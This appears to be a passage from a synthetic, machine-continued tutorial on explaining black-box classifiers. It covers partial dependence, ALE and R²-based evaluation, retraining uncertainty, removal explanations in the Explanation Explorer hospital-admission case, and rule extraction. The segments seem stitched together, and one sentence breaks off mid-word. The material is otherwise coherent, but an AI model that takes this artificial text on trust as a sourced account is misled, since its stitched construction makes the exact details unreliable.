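In the Boston regression, the share of land zoned for large plots had an importance of about 220 with ordinary shuffling but 0.72 with realistic shuffling, so nearly all of the original figure came from extrapolation. However, realistic shuffling measures only what a feature adds to the others, so a feature with a near-duplicate gets a low score. In the ten-feature simulation, raising the correlation between the first two features from 0 to 0.9 reduces the true importance of each by this measure from 0.167 to 0.033, even though their weights do not change. Hooker and Mentch prefer this to extrapolation, whereas *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* treats the underestimate as equally serious.

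Changing linked features together avoids having to divide their effect between them. If an analyst moves x₁ and x₂ together, models A and B produce the same line. In the product example, moving both features gives 0, 1 and 4. These numbers, which are also the conditional average for x₁, are misleading as the effect of x₁ alone but correct as the effect of the pair. For a diabetes model, the analyst can raise glucose by 20 units and HbA1c by the amount that usually accompanies that increase. According to Hooker and Mentch, the most reliable way to measure the importance of linked features is to remove or shuffle them together and then retrain the model.

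Spectra are an extreme case, because measurements at neighbouring wavelengths are closely related. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (Clarke, Yip and Nikolaou, 2026) studies models that estimate the gases in a distant planet's atmosphere from the light that passes through it. Changing the measurement at one wavelength at a time easily produces a spectrum that no atmosphere could have, and the model's response can be noisy. The paper's method changes neighbouring measurements together, using the known physical relationships between them.

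They first tested the method on a conventional, physics-based program, for which they could work out independently which wavelengths should matter. For the gases the program could determine, the measured importance matched the expected importance, even at the centre of a carbon dioxide band, where an ambiguity between different atmospheres reverses the response. They then applied the method to a neural network and found that it had learned the same ambiguity. Few fields offer such an independent check. A hospital, for example, has no physical theory of which entries in a patient's record should vary together, so it has to estimate this from its data.

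*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) lists highly correlated inputs among the conditions in engineering that standard explanation methods often handle poorly. Engineers can sometimes check a model's prediction for an unusual combination of inputs by running a new simulation, but a clinic usually cannot do the same with patients.

### Choosing a method

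Before relying on a one-feature curve, an analyst can work through four steps.

1. **Test for dependence.** Correlations between pairs are a start, but they miss curved relations and features that depend on several others at once. It is better to train a flexible model to predict glucose from the other features. If it does no better than guessing the average, an ordinary partial dependence curve is probably safe. Refitting the classifier without glucose is a further check.

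2. **Mark the unsupported regions.** Hooker and Mentch drew each individual curve as a solid line where the other features made the value plausible, and as a broken line elsewhere. In their simulation they knew the true distribution and took two standard deviations as the limit. With real data, the analyst can use the predictions from step 1 and the typical size of their errors. It is tempting to average only the solid parts, but different cases would then contribute at different values, and changes due to HbA1c would look like an effect of glucose.

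3. **Vary linked features as a group.** Someone who knows the field should confirm the groups, because two features can be linked in the data only through how one hospital records them.

4. **Compare the curves.** Centre partial dependence, ALE and the conditional average first.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | Links between features have little effect on this curve | Use the partial dependence curve, with its individual curves |
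| Partial dependence and ALE agree, the conditional average differs | The model responds to other features that accompany this one | Use either of the first two for the model; label the third as a group effect |
| Partial dependence and ALE differ | Poor extrapolation, or an interaction with a linked feature | Look at where the individual curves are broken lines, then plot the pair |
| The group's curve is stable when the model is retrained, but the one-feature curves change | The data determine the joint effect but not how to divide it | Report the group's curve |

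The last pattern is a realistic version of models A and B. If the prediction depends mostly on glucose in one training run and mostly on HbA1c in the next, the analyst can still describe how each fitted model divides the effect between them, but a clinic that retrains its model every year should not base a policy on that division.

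## Measuring how much of the model the curves capture

A diabetes model with 11 features has 11 partial dependence curves. An analyst who has checked each one may still not know how much of the model they describe together. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose finding out by using the curves to predict the model's scores:

1. Draw a curve for every feature from the training data, and shift each curve so that it averages zero over those cases.
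2. Take a new case and read each curve at that case's value.
3. Add the readings to the model's average score.
4. Repeat this for many new cases and compare the sums with the model's actual scores.

The comparison uses R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (model's score − sum)² / Σ (model's score − average score)²

An R² of 1 means the sums reproduce every score. At 0 they do no better than giving every case the average score, and below 0 they do worse.

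This example uses the diabetes model from the four-patient example and a hypothetical clinic with one patient for each combination of age and glucose. For brevity, the same patients are used to draw and test the curves.

| Patient | Model's score | Average + glucose reading + age reading | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or under, low glucose | 0.1 | 0.425 − 0.275 − 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 50 or under, high glucose | 0.5 | 0.425 + 0.275 − 0.125 | 0.575 |
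| Over 50, low glucose | 0.2 | 0.425 − 0.275 + 0.125 | 0.275 |
| Over 50, high glucose | 0.9 | 0.425 + 0.275 + 0.125 | 0.825 |

Every sum is off by 0.075, and R² is 1 − 0.0225 / 0.3875 = 0.942. The remaining 0.058 comes from the interaction between age and glucose. This share equals H² for this clinic because the model has only two features.

The test adds up the readings without fitting anything to them. A flexible learner trained on the readings might predict the scores better, but it could recover interactions that the curves do not show, and some of its accuracy would then come from the learner rather than the curves.

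Selbæk and Hammer compared partial dependence and ALE with two methods that explain single predictions. For each feature, SHAP averages its contribution to a prediction over every order in which the features could be added. LIME randomly alters a case, scores the altered versions and fits a linear formula to the scores, with more weight on versions close to the original. The definition of closeness is a modelling assumption, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, and a different weighting gives a different explanation. To turn either method's output into curves, Selbæk and Hammer sorted the cases into 20 bins by feature value and averaged the contributions in each bin.

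### The best additive summary

For independent features, Selbæk and Hammer prove that the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive summary of a model. No other additive function has a smaller mean squared error against the model's scores. The proof uses a functional decomposition, which splits the score into a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

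In the example, f₀ is the average score of 0.425, the glucose term is ±0.275 and the age term is ±0.125. The pair term is 0.075 for the first and last patients in the table and −0.075 for the other two.

The argument has three steps. First, if glucose is independent of the other features, patients with high glucose have the same mix of ages as everyone else. The partial dependence at a glucose value is then simply the average score of patients who have that value, and subtracting f₀ gives the glucose term. Second, the pair term averages zero at each age and at each glucose level, so it is uncorrelated with any function of one feature alone. The same is true of terms for three or more features. Third, let g be the sum of the curves and a be any other additive function. Because f − g contains only interactions, it is uncorrelated with g − a, and the errors add up:

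E[(f − a)²] = E[(f − g)²] + E[(g − a)²]

The right side is smallest when a equals g. So when the features are independent, a low R² means that the model relies heavily on interactions, and an additive model trained to imitate it would do no better than the curves do.

The first step fails when the inputs are dependent, as with the original four patients. Their scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the only one with high glucose is 70 years old. The sum of the curves gives the two older patients scores of 0.275 and 0.825, for an R² of 0.975. Another additive rule, which starts at 0.1 and adds 0.1 for age over 50 and 0.7 for glucose above 140, reproduces all four scores exactly. This is possible because no young patient has high glucose, so the glucose term can include the whole interaction.

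That rule would give a 30-year-old with high glucose a score of 0.8, but the model gives 0.5. The test measures how well an explanation reproduces the model's scores on cases like the real ones, so when features are dependent, a method can do better on the test and still describe the model less accurately outside the data.

### What the study found

Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real data sets with between 270 and 8,192 cases, among them the Pima diabetes data, heart disease records and spam e-mails. They added nine synthetic designs in which they controlled the interactions and correlations. They trained random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines (which score a case by its similarity to selected training cases) on each, and repeated everything on 20 random splits into training and test data.

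The table gives averages over the real data sets. The last column covers only the eight classification data sets and shows how well the sums rank cases by their true outcomes.

| Method | R² against the model | R² with each curve's values shuffled | Area under the ROC curve (AUC) against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.890 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.870 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.895 |
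| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.845 |

The shuffled column checks the test itself. Shuffling leaves the sizes of the effects unchanged but attaches them to the wrong feature values. After shuffling, all four methods did worse than the model's average score, so the test is sensitive to the shapes of the curves.

Partial dependence missed about 30 percent of the variation in the models' scores. ALE was not reliably better, although its design avoids the unrealistic queries that correlated features cause. SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real data sets but was slightly worse on all five synthetic designs with independent features, as expected from the theorem. LIME came last, partly because a penalty in its linear formulas shrinks their slopes and makes its curves too flat.

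The curves look much better when judged by how well they predict outcomes. The models reached an AUC of 0.917, only 0.027 above the partial dependence sums. But AUC depends only on the order of the cases, so a sum can rank patients well and still be far from the models' scores, which a clinic needs if it acts on a threshold of 0.5.

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that an accurate black box with curves performs well compared with a model that people can read. An additive model trained directly on the outcomes reached 0.900, so choosing it would lose some accuracy, and the curves convey nearly as much as the additive model does. But much of the black box's advantage over the additive model probably comes from interactions between features, which one-feature curves leave out. A clinic that chooses the black box for its extra accuracy would therefore learn little from the curves about where that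 accuracy comes from.

The averages also exclude one real data set, magic_telescope. Selbæk and Hammer dropped it because the partial dependence sums for its support vector machine were far less accurate than predicting the average, and this one result dominated every pooled figure. They acknowledge that this removed the clearest real example of the problem they warn about in their theorem. The 0.702 is therefore an average over data sets on which partial dependence did not fail catastrophically, so an analyst should run the test on the model at hand.

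R² can also be misleading when it is computed on log-odds. Some forests return probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite, so the program has to cap them at a finite value. On one data set where 60 percent of the predictions were exactly 0 or 1, the cap alone pushed R² down to −2.11.

Other ways of scoring explanations can fail at a more basic task, telling an intact explanation from a damaged one. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by known amounts and checked whether six measures rated the intact version better. Their own measure did 97 percent of the time, about as often as an established measure called faithfulness correlation. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on few features rated the damaged version better about two times in three.

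R² can be low for the whole model but high within a group of similar cases, as in the cancelling example once the cases are split by x₂. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives a related theorem for SHAP. If each feature's SHAP value hardly changes when the other features vary within a region, the model is close to additive there. With d features and a mean squared change of at most ε for each, some additive function approximates the model with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. This bound is loose. For 11 features whose SHAP values typically change by 0.01, it allows a typical error of 0.11. Fitting a curve to each feature's SHAP values and measuring the actual error is more informative.

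### The refitting test

The theorem also gives a quick check for dependence between features. The analyst multiplies each curve by a coefficient, chooses the coefficients that best reproduce the model's scores on the training data, and computes R² again on new cases. If the features are independent and there is enough data, the best coefficients are all 1 and R² cannot improve, so an improvement suggests that the features are dependent.

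For the original four patients, refitting multiplies the glucose curve by 1.27 and the age curve by 0.57. The steps become 0.7 and 0.1, and R² rises from 0.975 to 1. Selbæk and Hammer tried the test on synthetic data with known correlations between the features. The table shows the change in R² as a percentage of its value before refitting.

| Correlation | Gradient boosting | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
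|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (five designs) | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.60 | 4.8 | 18.0 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.85 | 7.1 | 59.0 | 3.9 | 38.0 |

The neural network gained so much at 0.85 because its curves had done badly before refitting, with an R² of 0.541, compared with 0.905 for the random forest. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that smooth models extrapolate worse than forests, which stretches or flattens the smooth models' curves, but they did not test this explanation.

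The size of the gain is hard to interpret. Random forests lost accuracy from refitting even when the features were independent, so an analyst needs to know what is normal for the type of model. A coarse grid or a noisy curve can also produce a gain. Finding no gain proves little, because an additive model's curves reproduce the model exactly, even when its features are strongly correlated.

On Selbæk and Hammer's real data sets, refitting raised the R² of partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15 percent. This suggests that skipping the refit lowers R² by more than the 1 to 2 percent they estimate for the correlations typical of real data. Refitting also nearly closed the gap with SHAP, which rose only to 0.823, so much of SHAP's lead came from the scale of the partial dependence curves. Even curves made by averaging the model's scores in each bin, without any explanation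 method, reached 0.781 after refitting.

### Error from the background sample

A curve can also be wrong because the analyst computed it from too few cases. For a fixed model, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, estimate this error from the individual scores that the analyst averages at each grid value v:

standard error = √( Σ [f(v, zᵢ) − PD(v)]² / (N(N − 1)) )

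The 95 percent interval is the curve plus or minus t standard errors. The value of t comes from the t-distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom and is about 2 for large samples. Suppose the background data contain 100 patients, half of them over 50. At glucose 160, half score 0.5 and half score 0.9, so the standard error is 0.020 and the interval runs from 0.66 to 0.74. With only the four original patients, the interval would run from 0.33 to 1.07, above the maximum possible probability of 1.

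The error in the curve's shape is often smaller than the error in its height. Between glucose 100 and 160, the scores of the 100 patients rise by 0.55 ± 0.03 on average. Without the interaction, every patient's score would rise by the same amount, so the choice of patients would not affect the average rise. Heiß and colleagues prove more generally that the choice of data points adds no variance to a centred partial dependence curve when the feature has no interactions in the model. Otherwise, this variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

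*Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, 2022) notes that this interval suits an audit of one particular model. A clinic can't use it to judge whether the curve would look the same if the developer retrained the model.

### Variation between retrained models

Retraining a model can change its curves far more than choosing a different background sample. Heiß and colleagues simulated 1,250 cases and deliberately overfitted a boosted model to them. When they repeated this with new data, the choice of background cases caused only about 3 percent of the variance in one feature's curve. Nearly all the rest came from differences between the trained models.

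To include this variation, Molnar and colleagues retrain the model on parts of the data:

1. Draw a random 63 percent of the cases, train the model on them and compute its curve on the remaining 37 percent.
2. Repeat this about 15 times with new random draws, and average the curves.
3. At each grid value, compute the variance s² of the m individual curves around their average.
4. Multiply s² by 1/m + n₂/n₁, where n₁ is the number of training cases and n₂ the number left out, and take the square root.
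5. Multiply the result by the t value for m − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.14 for 15 models, and draw the interval that far above and below the average curve.

The term n₂/n₁ corrects for overlap between the training sets, which makes the models more alike than models trained on fresh data would be. If 15 curves have a standard deviation of 0.05 at glucose 160, the interval is ±0.09 with the correction and ±0.03 without it.

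In simulations, the uncorrected 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 33 to 59 percent of the time, while the corrected intervals contained it 80 to 98 percent of the time. Drawing the training cases with replacement made the intervals somewhat wider and usually more reliable. Using more than about 20 models hardly narrowed the intervals and made them less reliable, because extra models add no information beyond what is in the data.

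The "right value" in these simulations was the average curve the learning algorithm would produce over many fresh data sets, not the true relationship. If a clinic uses a linear model for a risk that jumps at 140, all 15 curves will be straight lines, and a narrow interval around them will miss the jump.

Molnar and colleagues applied the procedure to records of 918 heart patients, using curves that averaged over realistic cases. The curve from a single random forest had a small bump in predicted risk around age 50. Averaging over 15 forests smoothed the bump, so part of it probably came from that one forest's training. In Molnar's earlier example with 1,599 wines, the models' estimates of alcohol's effect differed most at very low and very high alcohol levels.

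Averaging over retrained models can also give a steadier curve. For the overfitted model, Heiß and colleagues cut the variance nearly in half by training five models, each on four fifths of the data, and averaging the curves computed on the cases left out of each model's training. But the average describes what the algorithm tends to learn, and the single model a hospital runs may differ from it.

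### Other models that predict equally well

A developer could have chosen a different algorithm with nearly the same accuracy. In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) trained up to about 20 models of several types on each of 35 regression data sets. They kept the models whose error was within 5 percent of the best model's, averaged their curves and drew a 95 percent band around the average. In 15 of the 29 data sets where more than one model qualified, less than 70 percent of the best model's curve lay inside the band.

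This is less alarming than it sounds, because the band shows the uncertainty of the average curve. It tends to narrow as more models are added, and no single model's curve has to lie inside it. With two models, the band stretches from one curve to the other, so it contains both almost automatically. For forest fires, where 21 models qualified, it contained 14 percent of the best model's curve. To see whether good models disagree, an analyst can plot all their curves together.

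| What the analyst draws | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for one fixed model | The choice of background cases | Any change from retraining |
| Interval over about 15 retrained models | The choice of background and training cases | Errors that the algorithm makes every time |
| Curves of several equally accurate models | The choice among those models | Errors that all of them share |

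All three measures can miss extrapolation. If a model gives nearly the same strange score to every invented patient with a glucose of 250 and a healthy HbA1c, the interval at 250 will be narrow.

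## Grouping cases by the features that decide them

A hospital may admit one emergency patient with an infection and another with heart failure. A classifier that uses medication orders can predict both admissions correctly, but one-feature curves combine such patients. To find the different ways a model reaches the same label, an analyst can group the cases and look for the features that decide each group's label.

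### Class Signatures

Krause and colleagues tried this in 2016 with Class Signatures. It handles two classes and yes-or-no features, such as whether a patient received each drug, and works in four steps:

1. **Model.** Train a classifier and score every patient.
2. **Contrast.** Choose a high and a low threshold and drop everyone who scores between them, which leaves only patients with a clear prediction.
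3. **Cluster.** Sort the high-scoring patients into groups with similar records, then do the same for the low-scoring ones.
4. **Rank.** Order the drugs by how well they tell the groups apart.

The display has a column for each group and a row for each medication. In each cell, a bar extending right from the middle shows the percentage of the group who took the drug, and a bar extending left shows the percentage who did not. The b
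 colours show the patients' true outcomes. A darker background marks a drug that better distinguishes the group from the others. Users can read rough rules from the columns, for example that patients who took one drug but not another tend to have high scores.

A year later, Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017) wrote in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* that their earlier way of grouping cases by score had mostly reflected the structure of the data set, not the model's decisions. This happened because the scores determined only which patients entered the clustering and on which side, while the clustering compared whole records, including drugs that the model ignored.

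Suppose a model predicts admission for everyone who receives the antibiotic vancomycin, regardless of their other drugs. If half of these patients also take heart drugs and the other half take stomach drugs, the clustering may well find two groups, although the model predicts admission for all of them because of vancomycin. The heart and stomach drugs would then rank high because they separate the groups well.

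### Removal explanations

The 2017 system instead groups patients by what it takes to change their label. It uses removal explanations, which Martens and Provost introduced in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* for models that read text. For a hospital patient, a removal explanation is a set of drugs in the record. Deleting all of them changes the predicted label, but deleting only some of them does not. The search for one goes as follows:

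1. Delete each drug in turn, note the new score and put the drug back.
2. Delete the drug that moved the score furthest towards the threshold, and leave it out.
3. Repeat with the remaining drugs until the label changes.
4. Clean up by putting the deleted drugs back one at a time. If the label stays changed without deleting a drug, that drug is not part of the explanation.

For example, a patient on drugs A, B and C might have a score of 0.80 from a model that predicts admission above 0.53. Removing A alone gives 0.60, removing B gives 0.70 and removing C gives 0.78. None of these changes the label, so the search keeps A out, because removing it had the largest effect, and removes a second drug. Removing B as well gives 0.45, which changes the label to "sent home". The clean-up step then checks whether both removals are needed. Putting A back raises the score to 0.70 and putting B back raises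 it to 0.60, both above the threshold, so the explanation is {A, B}. Removing both drugs lowers the score by 0.35, more than the sum of their separate effects (0.20 and 0.10), so they also interact.

At a threshold of 0.65, removing A would be enough.

#### Plateaus

The search can reach a plateau, where no single removal changes the score. Suppose a patient takes drugs D, E and F, and the score is 0.80 with at least one of D and E, but 0.30 with neither. Removing just one of them has no effect because the other remains. The patient's individual curves for D and E would therefore both be flat, even though the prediction depends on these two drugs.

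Krause and colleagues report that the original algorithm stops at this point. Theirs removes a drug at random and continues. It might remove F, which has no effect, then D, and then E, which changes the label. The clean-up puts F back and leaves {D, E}.

#### Why the set may not be the smallest

For a linear model, Martens and Provost proved that the search finds an explanation of the smallest possible size. Each feature adds a fixed amount to the score, so removing the three features with the largest contributions lowers the score at least as much as removing any other three.

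Interactions break this guarantee. Suppose that, for a patient on drugs W, X, Y and Z, removing W gives 0.60 and removing any one of the others gives 0.70. The search removes W first. It then removes Z, which gives 0.55, compared with 0.57 for X or Y. Removing X next gives 0.50, so the explanation is {W, X, Z}. If no two of these three drugs are enough, the clean-up cannot shorten it. Removing only X and Y might also give 0.50, but the search never tries that pair because it starts by removing W.

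Trying every combination would avoid the problem, but a patient with 20 drugs has more than a million possible sets, while the basic search needs at most 210 queries before the clean-up. Martens and Provost tested a compromise on web pages, trying to replace several words in each finished explanation with fewer words from the same page. This took up to two hours per explanation and shortened fewer than 1 percent of them, each by one word. It may be a more serious problem that the search sometimes finds no explanation at all. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) compared it with versions of LIME and SHAP adapted to the same task. The original search was usually fast and effective but found nothing for some cases with nonlinear models, whereas the LIME version worked consistently across all data sets and models.

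#### Cases whose label never changes

Krause and colleagues wanted an explanation for every patient, so they also removed the limit on explanation length. If the label stays the same after every drug is removed, their program lists all the patient's drugs as the explanation. Such a list means something different from {A, B} in the worked case, because the drugs in it may have had no influence on the label.

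This matters most for patients whom the model expects to go home. Martens and Provost designed their method to explain why a case belongs to a class of interest, such as web pages with adult content. A model assigns the other class by default when it finds too little evidence for the class of interest, and Martens and Provost expected explanations of correct default labels to be fairly meaningless. In an emergency department, the default is going home, and a patient may get that label because nobody ordered a drug for a serious condition. Removing features from the record cannot show that the absent drug mattered. Krause and colleagues did not let the search add drugs, because a single unrelated drug with a strong effect could outweigh the rest of the record.

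Removing drugs also involves extrapolation. Doctors often give medication through a saline drip, so deleting only the saline can produce a combination they rarely order.

### The Explanation Explorer

Once every patient has an explanation, the program puts all patients with the same set of drugs into one group. The Explanation Explorer lists these groups, one per row, with four pieces of information:

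- the first three drugs in the explanation, with a marker if there are more
- a bar divided into correct and incorrect predictions of each label
- the number of patients in the group
- the group's odds ratio, with error bars

The odds ratio compares the patients' true outcomes inside and outside the group:

odds ratio = (admitted / sent home, in the group) / (admitted / sent home, among everyone else)

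If 20 of a group's 40 patients were admitted, and 250 of the 1,000 others, the odds ratio is (20/20) / (250/750) = 3. Its 95 percent interval is

exp( ln(odds ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/20 + 1/20 + 1/250 + 1/750) )

or 1.6 to 5.7. For a group of eight patients with four admissions, the odds ratio would also be 3, but the interval would run from 0.7 to 12. The program draws an interval that includes 1 in red, because the group's outcomes may be no different from everyone else's.

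Users can sort the rows by size, by odds ratio or by how close the odds ratio is to 1. Sorting by odds ratio puts the most striking groups at the top, including some that are there by chance. Among 100 groups that don't really differ from the other patients, about five would have an interval that excludes 1.

Selecting a group opens a matrix of its cases. Each row is a distinct record and shows how many patients share it. Each drug has a column, and a filled cell means those patients received the drug. Another column shows the predicted label and whether it was right. In a rule matrix, the rows are rules instead of records. The program can put the drugs that best separate the outcomes on the left and sort the rows to match. Patients with identical drugs but different outcomes appear in separate rows, so the user can see cases that no model could tell apart using these features.

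### Predicting hospital admissions

Krause and colleagues developed the system over a year with two co-authors from NYU Langone Medical Center, a doctor and a machine learning expert. When the emergency department admits a patient, the patient occupies an emergency bed for about two hours while staff prepare one on a ward. Predicting admission early would let staff start preparing the bed sooner. Medication orders are the earliest recorded sign of the decision to admit, so the team tried to predict admission from these alone.

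The first data set had 5,980 patients, 28 percent of whom were admitted, and 398 medications. The team trained models on 1,196 patients and tested them on the other 4,784. A neural network reached a test AUC of 0.80, logistic regression and a random forest 0.79, and a naive Bayes model 0.52, little better than guessing. The team examined the neural network, although logistic regression had almost the same AUC and the search is guaranteed to find the smallest explanations for logistic regression.

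The table lists some of the groups they found.

| Explanation | What the display showed | What medical knowledge added |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium chloride | The largest group, with many errors and no significant odds ratio | A saline drip mostly supports other drugs, and only hydrates when used alone |
| Ibuprofen | A significant link with going home | These patients probably had pain with a harmless cause |
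| Vancomycin | A significant link with admission | It treats infections |
| Furosemide | A strong link with admission | It treats congestive heart failure |
| Ipratropium bromide and albuterol sulfate | Predicted to go home, but admitted about as often as patients overall | They treat lung diseases that can be chronic or need immediate care |
| Diatrizoate meglumine | Many errors and an odds ratio close to 1 | It is a contrast agent, given before a scan whose result is still unknown |

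Sodium chloride was the most common explanation and one of the least informative. Its group contained predictions of both labels, which seemed contradictory until the team opened the case matrix. The model predicted admission when patients received sodium chloride with other drugs, and predicted that they would go home when it was their only medication. Krause and colleagues deliberately merged cases that shared an explanation despite having opposite predictions, to draw attention to them, but they note that this can distort the odds ratio. If the predictions of admission were always right and the others were no better than guesses, a single odds ratio for the group would not describe either set accurately.

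The contrast agent is the clearest example of the display's limits. The display showed that the model did badly on patients given the agent, but a doctor had to explain that the scan would often settle whether to admit them and that its result was not in the data. Sorting the case matrix by the other drugs separated the admitted patients from the rest fairly well, but a rule based on that pattern would have been fitted to the test patients and might not work on new ones. The team decided to collect diagnoses instead.

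### Missing medication and leaked labels

The new data set was much larger, with 154,580 patients, 1,709 medications and 15,422 diagnoses. The team again kept most of it, 123,664 patients, for testing. They first trained a neural network without the diagnoses so they could compare it with the earlier model. The new network's AUC was only 0.68, down from 0.80.

A histogram of the scores had a tall spike at one value. In the Explanation Explorer, this spike corresponded to 62,776 patients with no medication, about half of the test set. The next largest group, ibuprofen, had 2,011 patients. The model gave all the patients without medication the same score and predicted that they would go home, but the hospital had admitted 11,394 of them, or 18 percent. The admission rate among the other patients was not much higher, at roughly 22 percent, so the absence of medication was a weak predictor of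 the outcome.

Krause and colleagues could not tell from the display why the records were empty, but they suspected an error in how the hospital had captured the data. The first data set had not included patients without medication, and when the team removed them from the new one, the best test AUC rose to 0.80. The apparent decline therefore came from a change in which patients were included.

The spike also affects how to read the ibuprofen group. The model predicted that a patient with an empty record would go home, so removing ibuprofen could not change the label for a patient who took only that drug and was also predicted to go home. These patients are in the ibuprofen group only because the program lists all of a patient's drugs when removing them doesn't change the label.

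When the team kept the patients without medication and added the diagnoses, the neural network's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.88. Some of this gain must have come from patients for whom the earlier model had no information. For patients with medication records, the diagnoses probably added less.

Almost all the explanations now consisted of diagnoses, such as sepsis and small bowel obstruction, and most drugs had disappeared, apart from strong indicators like ibuprofen and vancomycin. The largest group, with 2,619 patients, had the diagnosis "Unspecified", and 2,105 of them had been admitted. The team had to look into the hospital's procedures to find out that doctors had once been allowed to omit the diagnosis for patients they admitted, so the model had learned to associate a missing diagnosis with admission.

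The other diagnoses had a similar problem. Doctors make the final diagnosis at about the time they decide whether to admit the patient, so the model gets its most useful features too late to predict that decision early. This is label leakage, which means that the features contain information about the outcome that would not be available when the prediction is needed. According to Krause and colleagues, the model had become an approximate lookup table of admission rates by diagnosis. The display showed that diagnoses had replaced medications, but not when doctors entered the diagnoses, so someone who knew the department's routine had to supply that information. The same features would be legitimate in a model that runs after the decision, for instance to look for errors in old records.

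The team concluded that the weaker model, which used only medications, was more useful in practice because staff could act early on the kinds of cases it handled well and wait for the doctor's decision on the others. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it in the emergency department.

They also noticed cases that pointed to possible problems with patient care itself at the hospital, such as patients who had gone home although they had received drugs that doctors associate with a serious condition. The model helped by grouping similar cases so that a doctor could look at them.

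### Rivelo

*Interpreting Black-Box Classifiers Using Instance-Level Visual Explanations* (Tamagnini, Krause and colleagues, 2017) describes Rivelo, a program from the same research group that starts from individual features. The user picks a feature from a list ranked by how often each one occurs in explanations. The program then displays every explanation that contains that feature, with a coloured cell for each case and a cross on each wrong prediction. The user can also open the original records.

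They tried it on a random forest that classified 4,356 Yelp reviews of doctors as positive or negative, with an AUC of 0.875. The search explained 64 percent of the reviews with five words or fewer. Cleaning up the longer explanations raised this to 76.5 percent but took another hour and a half of computing.

Many of the frequent words, such as "friendly" and "recommend", were unsurprising. The word "Dr." was less obvious, but it often explained positive labels and was seldom wrong. The researchers read the reviews and found that satisfied patients tended to name their doctor, as "Dr." and a surname, while dissatisfied ones wrote "the doctor". This is the likely reason the word was associated with good reviews.

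Tamagnini and colleagues had not yet tested Rivelo with users. In a work-in-progress study, *A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations* (2018), Krause, Perer and Bertini later found that aggregated explanations significantly affected people's ability to detect biases in data. The comparisons offered in the study included one between correct and incorrect predictions. This evidence is more direct than that from the hospital study, where the people who found the problems had also helped to build the tool.

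### Later ways of grouping by explanation

Grouping only identical explanations can scatter related cases. If some patients have the explanation {A, B}, others {A, B, C} and others {A, B, D}, they fill three rows, and a user may overlook that all of them share A and B. In *CFIRE*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) look for sets of features that recur in at least a chosen share of the explanations. To shorten the list, they drop any set that always occurs together with some further feature, since the larger set covers the same cases. In their example of six explanations built from five features, 19 sets occur in at least half of the explanations, and seven remain after this step. They then turn these sets into rules. They tested the method on 50 accurate models for each of 14 data sets, because models that predict equally well can give a case the same label for different reasons.

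Removal explanations suit records in which most features are absent, such as drug lists. A glucose value cannot be absent in the same sense, so many later systems group cases by their SHAP values, which also work for numerical features. *SUBPLEX* (2020) lets users interactively explore such explanations in subgroups of a data set. *ReasonX* (2026) notes that most methods for explaining groups cluster explanations of single cases.

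In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama (2026) simulated 1,500 cases with ten features, spread evenly so that the data had no groups. Cases mostly belonged to the third of three classes if one of their first two features was positive and the other negative. A two-dimensional map of the raw data showed no clusters. On maps of the SHAP values from a decision tree, a boosted tree model and a neural network, the third class split into two clusters, depending on which of the two features was positive. The decision tree also produced many small clusters that corresponded to its leaves, so the number of groups depends partly on the type of model.

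However, clustering explanations sometimes reveals no more than the structure of the data. *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (2026) grouped small census areas by the SHAP values behind their predicted gaps in internet use. Two groups fitted best, but they only separated rural areas from the rest. The paper therefore used three, and still described the result as largely a rural divide. The model may rely on that distinction, in which case the groups are correct, but an analyst would learn little from them that a map wouldn't show.

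The maps can also mislead. *ShapDBM* (2026) warns that when thousands of points overlap, the order they are drawn in determines which class is visible. In one example, a class seemed to occupy a solid, compact region, but its actual shape was much more complicated. The paper's alternative assigns a predicted class to every pixel of the map, including those where no case lies.

*XALIGN* (2026) replaces such maps with a matrix that has a row for each feature and a column for each range of values. Each cell's colour shows the average SHAP-style contribution of the cases in that range, and the program displays extracted rules alongside. The matrix is easier to read than a cloud of points, but it groups cases by feature value rather than by explanation, so opposite contributions within a range can still cancel out.

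## Extracting rules and displaying them as a matrix

A removal explanation lists the drugs behind a patient's label. For a measurement such as glucose, a doctor also needs to know the value at which the label changes. A rule such as IF glucose > 175 THEN high risk gives that value. An analyst can get rules for any classifier by training a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the classifier's outputs. TREPAN did this with a decision tree in 1996. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) uses TREPAN's idea of querying the model on newly generated cases, but learns a rule list, an ordered series of IF-THEN rules in which the first rule that fits a case decides its label. It displays the list as a matrix for doctors, bank staff and other experts who have to work with a classifier but know little about machine learning.

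### From a classifier to a matrix

1. Estimate how the feature values are distributed in the training data.
2. Draw new, simulated cases from that distribution.
3. Run the classifier on them and record its labels.
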